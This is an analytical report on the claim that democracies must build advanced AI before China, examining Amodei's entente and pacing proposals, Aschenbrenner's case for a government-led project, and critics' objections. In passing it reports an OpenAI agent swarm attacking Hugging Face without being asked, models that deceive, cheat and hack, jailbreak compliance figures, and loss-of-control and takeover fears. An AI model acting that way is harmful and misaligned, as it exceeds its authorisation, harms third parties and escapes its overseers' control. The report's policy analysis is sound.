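# The claim that democracies must build advanced AI before China

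## The claim that democracies must build advanced AI before China

Many of the people who build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and many of the officials who support them, argue that democracies must build advanced AI before China does. They reason that AI will soon be powerful enough to shift the balance of power between states, and that China is an authoritarian state with strong AI companies, so a democracy that holds back gives the advantage to a dictatorship. People make this claim in debates about chip exports and data centres, and when explaining why they work on a technology they consider dangerous. This report calls it the rivalry argument when it serves as a reason to work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the effort to build the next ones.

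Heads of AI companies have made the claim in public for years. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, warned in a 2024 newspaper article that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI could force companies to share user data and could develop new cyberweapons. His proposals included a US-led coalition with strong security to protect its lead and far more data centres and power plants (Fortune, 2024). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has based an "entente strategy" on the claim, in which a coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI and uses it to set the terms for others. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of congressional hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to rivalry between nations.

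Politicians from both parties in Washington make the claim. President Biden insisted in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Republican and a Democratic senator making similar statements. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further that month: "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this" (quoted in Elgan, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*, 2026).

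### AGI, superintelligence and decisive advantage

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can, though definitions vary slightly. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires a match only on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The 2026 paper suggests that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice.

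Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the term "decisive strategic advantage" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in 2014 as a lead large enough to achieve "complete world domination". That is a much higher bar than having the better army or the richer economy, and conflating the two kinds of advantage causes a good deal of confusion.

### Three versions of the claim

People who agree that democracies must stay ahead of China can want very different things.

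The most modest version of the claim is that democracies should keep a lead. *2028*, a policy paper published by the AI company Anthropic in May 2026, sets out this version in full. Anthropic wants the US government to tighten its limits on selling advanced chips to China and to stop Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). It thinks these two measures together could let democracies lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also argues that a wide lead is safer than a narrow one, because close competitors feel pressure to release models without proper checks. It warns against the word "race" because it wrongly suggests a finish line.

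The race version of the claim is that democracies should reach AGI or superintelligence first and as fast as possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the most careful definition of racing, which is that an actor races if it makes its decisions about frontier AI mainly to get there before others. Such an actor avoids anything that would slow its own work, whether regulation or voluntary restraint, and tries to slow its competitors. Anthropic also wants to slow competitors, so the refusal to slow its own work is what distinguishes a racer. Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, says Americans should be as careful as humanly possible, "but we cannot slow down" (quoted by Thiessen in *The AI danger that matters most?*, 2026).

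In the state-run version of the claim, the government leads development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued at greater length for a government-led race.

Several prominent people accept the first version and reject the other two. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei calls for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. He wants to do this without giving up the American lead. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had already signed a statement in July asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever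 becomes necessary, according to Fortune (2026). In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, Harjas (2026) also wants America to stay ahead. For that reason, he argues against pushing the frontier until the companies can keep out state-backed hackers, since a stolen system would wipe out the lead at the worst moment.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a broad technological advantage over China need not include a race to superintelligence. Wanting to compete doesn't commit anyone to a state project either, since some people accept the race but want the state to stay out of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) describes this camp as opposing any restrictions on AI companies, for fear that China would win, and opposing controls on chip exports as well. The paper also criticizes the single government-led project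 as "a destabilizing bid for dominance".

The difference between seeking a cautious lead and racing can disappear, though. Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, a condition that Bauschard examines in *The Race to What?* (2026). A country twelve months ahead can use up to twelve months for safety work. If China speeds up, the lead shrinks, and once it is gone, a person who wanted a cautious lead has to move as fast as any racer. The time available for safety therefore depends on how the lead is measured, and Bauschard shows that this is hard to settle. America might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and phones.

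### What has to be true

All three versions rest on the same five premises. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out close relatives of the first four.

1. Powerful AI is near.
2. Leading in it gives lasting power.
3. China would otherwise lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be worse than a democratic one.
5. The builders can control what they build.

Recent events have supported the first premise, that AGI is near, more than the others. If AGI were forty years off, few people would feel any urgency about building it before China. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at 50%, and estimates have since moved much earlier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that Amodei expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two. There is also practical evidence of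 progress. With access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

The usual argument for the second premise is that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, the country with the better systems will improve them faster and widen its lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates the speedup with an AI that does research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. If the whole workforce speeds up progress only tenfold, a decade of development fits into a year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces the remaining steps, from faster research to new weapons and then to the power to disarm every rival at little cost.

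Katzke and Futerman point to two demanding steps in this long argument. The jump in military power must come too fast for others to match, and it must defeat nuclear deterrence, because no one can dominate a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from defeating deterrence. The race version of the claim needs this premise in full, because without a decisive advantage the race has no finish line. People who only want democracies to keep a lead can assume less. Anthropic, for instance, rests much of its case on the idea that whoever leads will shape the rules and norms for everyone.

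The third premise can mean that China is already racing or that it would get there first if democracies eased off, and speakers often conflate the two. Anthropic says only China and the United States have well-funded, highly talented companies chasing the frontier, and puts the best American models at least several months ahead. But it also cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading chip designer, produces 4 percent as much total computing power as its American rival Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent as much in 2027. This shortage gives America more room to slow down, provided Chinese companies cannot offset it with smuggled chips and distillation. Rendall and colleagues see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, add that the premise may help make itself true, because officials use talk of a race to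 authorise spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race.

Proponents support the fourth premise by pointing to what the Chinese state does now. Anthropic describes security agencies' use of facial recognition, biometric collection and surveillance in Xinjiang, and argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited repression, but that powerful AI could remove this limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish a nation's self-interest in winning, which requires only that a rival with a decisive advantage would threaten it, from the moral case, which requires that a democratic victory be much better for the world. A researcher who feels that the work is right, and not merely good for America, needs the moral case, which depends on what democracies would do with such power as well as what China would do.

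Amadori and colleagues treat the fifth premise as the dividing line between people who expect the first builder of superintelligence to dominate the world and people who expect humanity to lose control of it. The two groups largely agree about how fast AI will advance. If nobody can control superintelligence, it hardly matters which country builds it, and some of the field's best-known researchers accept that losing control could end in human extinction. Bauschard accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey China. The charge is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run the very risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and raises military domination as the danger if China gets past those risks. His argument relies on democracies being more likely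 than China to keep control. That is easier to defend than a promise of safety, but it leaves open whether democracies are likely enough to keep control.

### Permission, excuse and duty

The rivalry argument also affects how researchers stand with their peers. Professional stigma is disapproval by colleagues and the public that discredits a kind of work and the people who do it. For example, scientists can legally take money from tobacco companies, but some medical journals refuse to publish the results. A taboo is a stronger, shared prohibition under which people hardly consider the act at all, and few biologists consider cloning a child. Frontier AI is clearly not taboo, since companies advertise the work and presidents encourage it. It is harder to say whether it carries a stigma, and among whom.

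A person can defend work that others disapprove of by calling it allowed, excusable, or a duty, and these defenses are easy to confuse. If the work is allowed, as making paint is for a chemist, it needs no justification and the critic has no complaint. If it is excusable, the critic is right about the work but should judge the worker less harshly. A chemist who makes poison gas because soldiers are holding his family has done something terrible, yet most people would forgive him. If the work is a duty, whoever refuses it is to blame, and the critic has to justify objecting to it. A chemist who alone can make gas masks for a city under attack would deserve blame for staying at home.

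"Someone else will build it anyway" is an excuse: if refusing to join changes nothing, then joining adds no harm. This gives nobody a reason to be proud of the job, and an engineer in Beijing can use it just as well as one in San Francisco. According to the rivalry argument, however, refusing harms one's country, and perhaps free people everywhere. Amodei comes close to saying this when he writes that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

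The two defences are hard to reconcile. If another American would take the job tomorrow, one American's refusal does no harm to America, so there is neither guilt in accepting the job nor a duty to take it. Even if all five premises are true, they show only that democracies should build advanced AI. To conclude "I must help build it", a person also has to believe that their own contribution makes a difference, which is easier to believe of a chief scientist than of one engineer among thousands. They also need a reason to do frontier research in particular, since anyone persuaded by Harjas could serve the same cause by securing the companies against theft.

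Three questions still need evidence. The first is whether the argument is sound, which depends on the five premises and on whether racing benefits the nation that races even if they hold. The second is whether the argument motivates the people who cite it. They may have taken their jobs for the pay, the technical puzzles or the clever colleagues, and adopted the argument about China afterwards. The third is whether the argument reduces disapproval of them. That will depend on the audience, because an appeal to national survival that satisfies a Senate committee may not persuade a former colleague who thinks the work could kill everyone.

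## Amodei's strategy of a coalition of democracies, 2024 to 2026

Dario Amodei has set out the rivalry argument at greater length than most heads of frontier AI companies, and he has revised it in public for two years. He began in October 2024 with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about how AI might cure diseases and end poverty. He saw no reason to think that AI would favour democracy or peace by itself, since it could help dictators censor people as well as help dissidents. So he sketched a plan for democracies called the entente strategy, which he offered as his best guess.

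Amodei's plan concerns "powerful AI", his preferred term for something close to AGI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) repeats his 2024 definition of it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on tasks that take weeks, and can run as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A state that had this before its rivals would in effect gain a second population of top scientists, engineers and military planners.

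### The entente strategy, step by step

First, a coalition of democracies secures the supply chain for AI chips. No country makes the most advanced chips alone. Nvidia designs them in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC uses. The plan needs a coalition partly because one member selling freely to the other side could undo the work of the rest.

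Second, the coalition scales up quickly by building more data centres and training larger models. Amodei's confidence in this step comes from the scaling laws that he and his co-founders helped to document, under which AI systems get predictably better as developers add computing power and training. Third, the coalition blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Both steps are meant to widen the coalition's lead.

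Fourth, the coalition turns its lead into military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. Fifth, it offers the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in return for their support, which is the carrot. He compared this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology abroad. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

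The coalition's lead can be temporary at the start, because Amodei expects AI to help build better AI and expects the coalition to become more attractive as it grows. The plan is weakest in its final stage, which relies on a nuclear-armed state watching its position worsen for years and then choosing to settle, when it could also try sabotage, theft or war. The plan also sets aside no separate time for safety work, and the aim to "scale quickly" leaves less time for it.

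The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, attributes the name "entente" to both Amodei and RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. He adds that others privately call the idea "hegemony" or "crush China". Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies on a 2024 RAND report for the judgement that frontier companies are not on track to secure themselves against a hostile state, which makes the plan harder to carry out because any lead is open to theft.

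### Chips and the two scenarios for 2028

The third step soon dominated the argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American reasoning model. It was built on an earlier model that DeepSeek said had cost only about $6 million to train. Many commentators concluded that American export controls had failed. Amodei replied the same month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a cost in line with the usual yearly fall in prices. He also argued that cheaper training wouldn't reduce the need for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models.

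Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could also get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have them, at least for a while, and they might turn a short lead into a lasting one. He therefore thought the outcome would depend on export controls. He said the goal was to stop China from gaining military dominance, and that its people should still share AI's scientific and medical benefits.

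His company, Anthropic, took the same position. In its statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, it said the need for democracies to keep the lead should be one of the central subjects of the next summit. In December, Chhabra (2025) testified for Anthropic before a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. He also criticised the Biden administration for acting too slowly to extend America's lead.

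In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* added a warning that democracies themselves could misuse powerful AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei wants civil liberties laws to prevent governments from abusing it at home, and great caution over autonomous weapons and surveillance. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over such limits came soon afterwards. The essay also contained a first version of the trade Amodei would propose in September. He still considered it untenable to stop the technology or slow it substantially, but he argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build more carefully. He wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that powerful AI would very likely arrive within those years.

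*2028*, the policy paper that Anthropic published in May, applies this reasoning to two imagined futures. In the first, Washington has stopped most chip smuggling, closed off the foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent American chips, and made distillation much harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a major advance in 2028, no Chinese company has anything similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs much of the world economy, Chinese companies sell to a small group of autocracies, and security teams use the best models to shut Chinese hackers out of American networks. As with the carrot in Amodei's 2024 strategy, the benefits of American AI draw more countries to the American side, which helps it stay ahead and gives Washington leverage in negotiations with Beijing.

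In the second future, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has adopted them faster in its economy and armed forces. Its hackers have gained more access to critical systems around the world. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres across poorer countries on older chips, which they can export because licensed, smuggled and rented American chips meet the demand at home. Because China gains influence in this future without having the best model, Anthropic counts four fronts in the competition: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's ability to stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

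The paper explains well how China keeps up. It cites federal charges over the diversion of servers worth $2.5 billion, and press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia, which is legal because the law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use. Its choice of futures is more open to criticism. Both depend on how well America enforces its rules, and neither includes a serious loss of control over an American system, though the paper warns that close competition discourages careful testing. It also omits a third future, in which both countries agree to slow down. Within four months, Amodei was writing about both possibilities.

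Anthropic continued to emphasize competition through the early summer. In June, The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* said that *Policy on the AI Exponential* portrayed AI as a strategic weapon of states. Anthropic had published that essay with a call for binding audits of frontier models. A month later, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic was urging tighter export controls and warning that Chinese rivals were quickly closing the gap through distillation.

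### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei reversed the second step, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies should no longer scale as quickly as they could. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm whose goals were no better aligned could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

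Amodei had opposed a pause in 2023 because he thought the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could use extra time to study these behaviors. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they can verify compliance. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, records that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder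 Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay or its direction the same day.

Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and he wanted any slowdown in democracies to be "limited by the lead" they held over authoritarian regimes. To protect that lead, he again proposed withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from China, along with a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and better security at AI companies. These details come from *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026), which is a hostile account but quotes the essay at length.

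In November, Amodei put the plan into a form that Congress could use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later frontier models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) points out that in September Amodei had suggested either capping the computing power that companies spend on research or blocking models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards. He now prefers the thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer.

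In the sequel, Amodei still rejects a halt to AI development as both infeasible and undesirable, and his first reason is that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also repeats his newer proposal that the United States pursue coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he praises the White House for setting up an incident hotline with Beijing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Amodei backs three export-control bills and thinks America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

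Amodei's strategy has changed less than the headlines suggested. Only his position on pace has clearly reversed. Each essay since 2024 has proposed stricter chip controls, and he still holds that democracies must not come second. Anthropic had already supported talking to China about safety in May. Such talks had previously been presented as one of the benefits of being ahead, but in September they became one of the plan's three steps.

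### How much time a lead buys

The size of the lead limits how long America can delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies would reach some dangerous level of capability in January 2028 and Chinese companies would reach it nine months later, in October. America could take up to nine months to test and repair its systems and still arrive no later than China. It could instead work at half speed for eighteen months, losing half a month of its lead each month.

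In either case, a country that uses up a nine-month lead on one generation of models has no lead left for the next unless it gets ahead again.

Uncertainty about the lead further reduces how long a government can slow down. If analysts can say only that the lead is between three and nine months, a government that refuses to fall behind can safely slow down by only three months, because a longer delay might exceed the lead. Theft could eliminate the lead overnight. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. If Chinese agents stole the weights of the best American model, the American government might not know, and might keep slowing down because it believed it was still ahead.

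In May Anthropic estimated that the best American models were at least several months ahead of China's, and Parrack also thinks the lead in research is a few months. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two by slowing down, but by his own rule democracies cannot yet slow down that much. They could if their lead grew to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic set as its target in May, which explains why Amodei regards export controls as part of the case for slowing down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even 12 to 24 months would be far too short, because he expects that making the risk very small would take many years.

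The strategy also uses the same lead for two purposes. In the May paper it gives America leverage over Beijing and time to set the world's rules, while in the September essay the companies use it up on safety. Once America has used its nine-month lead for testing, it can no longer bargain with it. Better export controls can ease this conflict by slowing China down, but they can't remove it.

However, the United States could probably delay for longer than the length of its lead. Treating the lead as the limit assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but Anthropic itself says that Chinese companies stay close partly by copying American models. A company that learns from the leader will slow down somewhat when the leader does, so a month of American delay should shorten the lead by less than a month.

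Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, finds another reason in the difference between having more chips and being ahead in research. He estimates that America has about nine times China's computing power for AI, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so he estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. On these estimates, it could match its rival's speed with under a third of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security.

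The chips left over from research would give America an advantage even if the two countries' models were equally good. Say China has one unit of computing power and America has nine, and China puts half of its unit into research. If America matched that half, it would have 8.5 units left for running AI in its economy and armed forces, and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Stealing a model wouldn't provide the chips to run it on that scale. Parrack's calculation is preliminary, and it depends on export controls continuing to work and on extra AI workers being as useful as he supposes. Still, it is a better reply to Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, than a lead counted in months, because a country with nine times the chips can slow down for a while without giving up its advantage.

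Finally, the limit depends on China continuing at full speed. If both countries slowed equally, the American lead would last as long as the agreement did. Each month of delay that America could verify in China would allow another month of delay at home. The third step of the plan is therefore much more valuable than its place at the end suggests, and Lifland would put it near the beginning. He wants to pause research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he would go back to developing as slowly as possible without losing, which is close to what Amodei proposes from the start.

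### The critics and Amodei's answers

Tegmark attacked the entente strategy the same month Amodei published it. He thinks it is flawed regardless of a person's ethics or view of China, and that it goes against America's security interests. He argues that developers are much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of the race would be no more able to control it than the loser.

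The 2026 essays largely address this. In 2024 Amodei wrote mainly about the benefits of AI and said little about the problem of control. By November 2026 he was proposing that a government agency should be able to stop a company from training a model. He thinks the danger depends on how carefully people build AI and that the right choices can make it very small, so he rejects the comparison to a throw of the dice with fixed odds. He also thinks Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

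But evaluators and thresholds can only show whether a company controls its system, not give it that control. In a September post that Mok reproduces, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to have one. The size of the slowdown is also in doubt. In Lifland's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days, if kept up throughout, would delay it by about two weeks.

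Tegmark's objection is strongest if democracies have used up their lead and their best model still fails its safety tests. The September limit allows caution only while they can delay without China pulling ahead, so at that point they would go on. Amodei's promise to stop applies only if he decides that safe AI is impossible, and a failed test shows only that it isn't ready. Someone who agrees with Tegmark thinks an uncontrolled system would be a catastrophe whoever built it, and would want the decision to depend on the test alone.

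Bauschard accepts more of Amodei's case, including the point that America can't simply stop while China continues, but he complains that Amodei never says what it means to lead or to dominate. He thinks a lead is hard to measure and matters only when it changes what one side can do to the other. China would have a serious advantage if it could break into American weapons systems and America could neither detect the attack nor recover from it, regardless of how the two countries' models ranked. He also asks how a better model would lead to military domination, since a country that wants AI-driven drones still needs minerals, factories, engineers and trained units.

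Anthropic had answered part of this before Bauschard asked. Its four fronts distinguish having the best model from having the most widely used one, and it gives at least one example of the kind he demands. If a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help, the Chinese state could have used it on American infrastructure before anyone else had such a tool. That would be a definite advantage, but far short of dominating democracies. Amodei's September essay offers drones as an example of how a country might do that, but Anthropic's claim that a government can field a new capability within weeks doesn't account for the factories needed to build them.

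Bauschard also argues that a very large American lead could make China think it must act soon or lose its chance. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it believed American companies were nearing AGI. This risk applies directly to the last step of the entente strategy, in which the isolated adversary gives in. Anthropic replies that talks go best when America is far ahead, because America then has more to offer and less to fear. That may be true if China expects to get something worthwhile in the end, but it is less convincing if China expects to be permanently weaker, and the essays do little to show which China would expect.

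Other critics doubt that China is the threat Amodei takes it for. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an article in Current Affairs, objects that authoritarianism describes how a state treats its own people and doesn't make it a danger to others. That is a fair reply to anyone whose only evidence is surveillance in Xinjiang, but Anthropic also points to China's hacking of foreign governments and companies and its exports of surveillance technology to other autocracies. That evidence supports the view that China threatens other countries, though not that it would try to conquer them.

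Shultz thinks Amodei implies, without evidence, that the Chinese don't worry about losing control of AI. The May paper did offer some evidence about Chinese practice. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any results from safety evaluations by the previous year. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show weak protection against misuse by customers, but they are much less useful for judging whether a system would escape its makers' control. On that question, Shultz has the stronger argument when he rejects Amodei's description of American companies as "carefully preventing" such risks, since Amodei wrote the same essay because an American company's agents had broken into somebody else's computers.

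Amodei's strategy also attempts to restrain China and cooperate with it at the same time. Shultz thinks talk of Chinese military domination damages the relationship on which any safety agreement would depend. But rivals have signed arms agreements while refusing to sell each other weapons, so the combination isn't absurd. In a September television interview that Shultz describes, Amodei would grant only that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons. Such a ban would be worth having, but it would not change the speed of AI development, so it would not give democracies any extra time.

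## The case for a government-led race

Amodei wants the government to protect America's lead while private companies build the AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks no private company is fit to build superintelligence, and that the American state will have to take charge. He published this view in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, in June 2024, four months before Amodei's entente strategy. The essays contain much of that strategy, including the coalition of democracies and the comparison with Atoms for Peace. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control superintelligent systems, and had written an internal memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI then fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. He has a financial interest in the subject because he later started an AGI investment firm, which he discussed on the Dwarkesh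 Podcast.

### From AGI to a state project

The argument starts with AGI, which Aschenbrenner calls "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He extrapolates from the growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power behind a model with the gains from better algorithms. By his reckoning, that growth took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4), and another jump of the same size would bring AGI. AGI would then take over AI research. In *IV. The Project*, the chapter on the state's role, he imagines a hundred million AGIs making a decade's progress in a year, with superintelligence arriving by 2030.

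Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

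But he doesn't think American companies can hold such a lead, because they can't keep secrets. China could build data centres faster than America, since it added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as America has in total. It could also steal any technology it couldn't invent. An expert could explain the most valuable algorithms in an hour-long call, and a thief who copied the weights would have the finished system. So he concludes that the government must step in to guard the work, put the system under a lawful chain of command, make the hard decisions about safety, and bring allies together.

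The military step of the argument is the weakest. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had spent decades building the equipment it used. The risk of theft is serious even if one rejects that step, because a stolen model could do great harm even if nuclear deterrence held. But that risk supports state help with security, which is much less than a state project.

Aschenbrenner also describes his main claim as "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting a government project more than recommending one. But he does recommend it, as the only sane option. The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence, since governments often do things that turn out badly.

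### Why he wants a two-year lead

Aschenbrenner expects that at some point in the race American developers will need to stop for perhaps six months to check that they still control their systems, or move a large share of their computing power to safety research. A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead. But if America were only two months ahead, the same delay would put China four months in front, and he thinks America would almost certainly carry on without the checks.

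Aschenbrenner has little hope for a treaty, because if a few months' lead could be decisive, either side could win the race by secretly breaking the agreement. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that America would win. China would then get a promise of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on superintelligence.

A single national project would make such a delay easier. When several American companies compete, one that stops for six months loses ground to the others, whether or not China is close behind. A merged project could stop without losing ground to domestic rivals. In this respect, the case for merging the companies is stronger than the case for racing, because it would hold even if China had no AI industry. Amodei's 2026 proposal for common limits aims at the same result without a merger.

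However, a government that considers its lead vital would find it hard to give up any of that lead for safety. Aschenbrenner writes that a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from far superhuman ones, and that the free world's survival is at stake. A president who believed this would find it very hard to approve a six-month delay because of an ambiguous safety test. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident a government would handle such decisions competently, but he thinks competing start-ups would do worse.

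### His forecasts at the end of 2026

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026. Most of the forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on course, but most of the political ones had not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and Washington had loosened export controls.

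Events since May have mostly strengthened the technical side of the case. Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations of AI, perhaps including autonomous hacking of critical systems, and a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July fits the first forecast fairly well, and Bessent's warning in September about a Chinese victory fits the second. Aschenbrenner also expected AI to begin automating software engineering widely by 2027 or 2028, and by September 2026 Amodei was attributing faster progress to AI systems that help build their successors.

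Aschenbrenner's prediction of AGI by 2027 still has a year left. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. That was reasonable in August 2024, but progress since then has favoured the prediction.

His forecast about Chinese chips looks worse. He thought there was a very reasonable chance that China would make adequate AI chips in large numbers within a few years, and he expected electricity to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. But according to the analysis that Anthropic cited in May, Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, so America has more time to decide whether it wants a state project.

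The project isn't late yet, since Aschenbrenner expected it to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028. He also says it could take many forms, from nationalisation to defence contracts like Boeing's, so some future arrangement will probably fit his description. A fairer test is whether the leading companies have merged, whether a few hundred core researchers have moved to a secure site, and whether the government commands the systems they build. By December 2026 none of this had happened. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, consists of voluntary commitments by companies that remain private and separate.

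Aschenbrenner compares the shift he expects in government to March 2020, when American officials went from playing down Covid to spending trillions within weeks. If governments do change course that suddenly, their slow movement in 2026 is weak evidence of what they will do in 2028, and his political forecast will be hard to disprove before its deadline.

### Two proposals and a science programme

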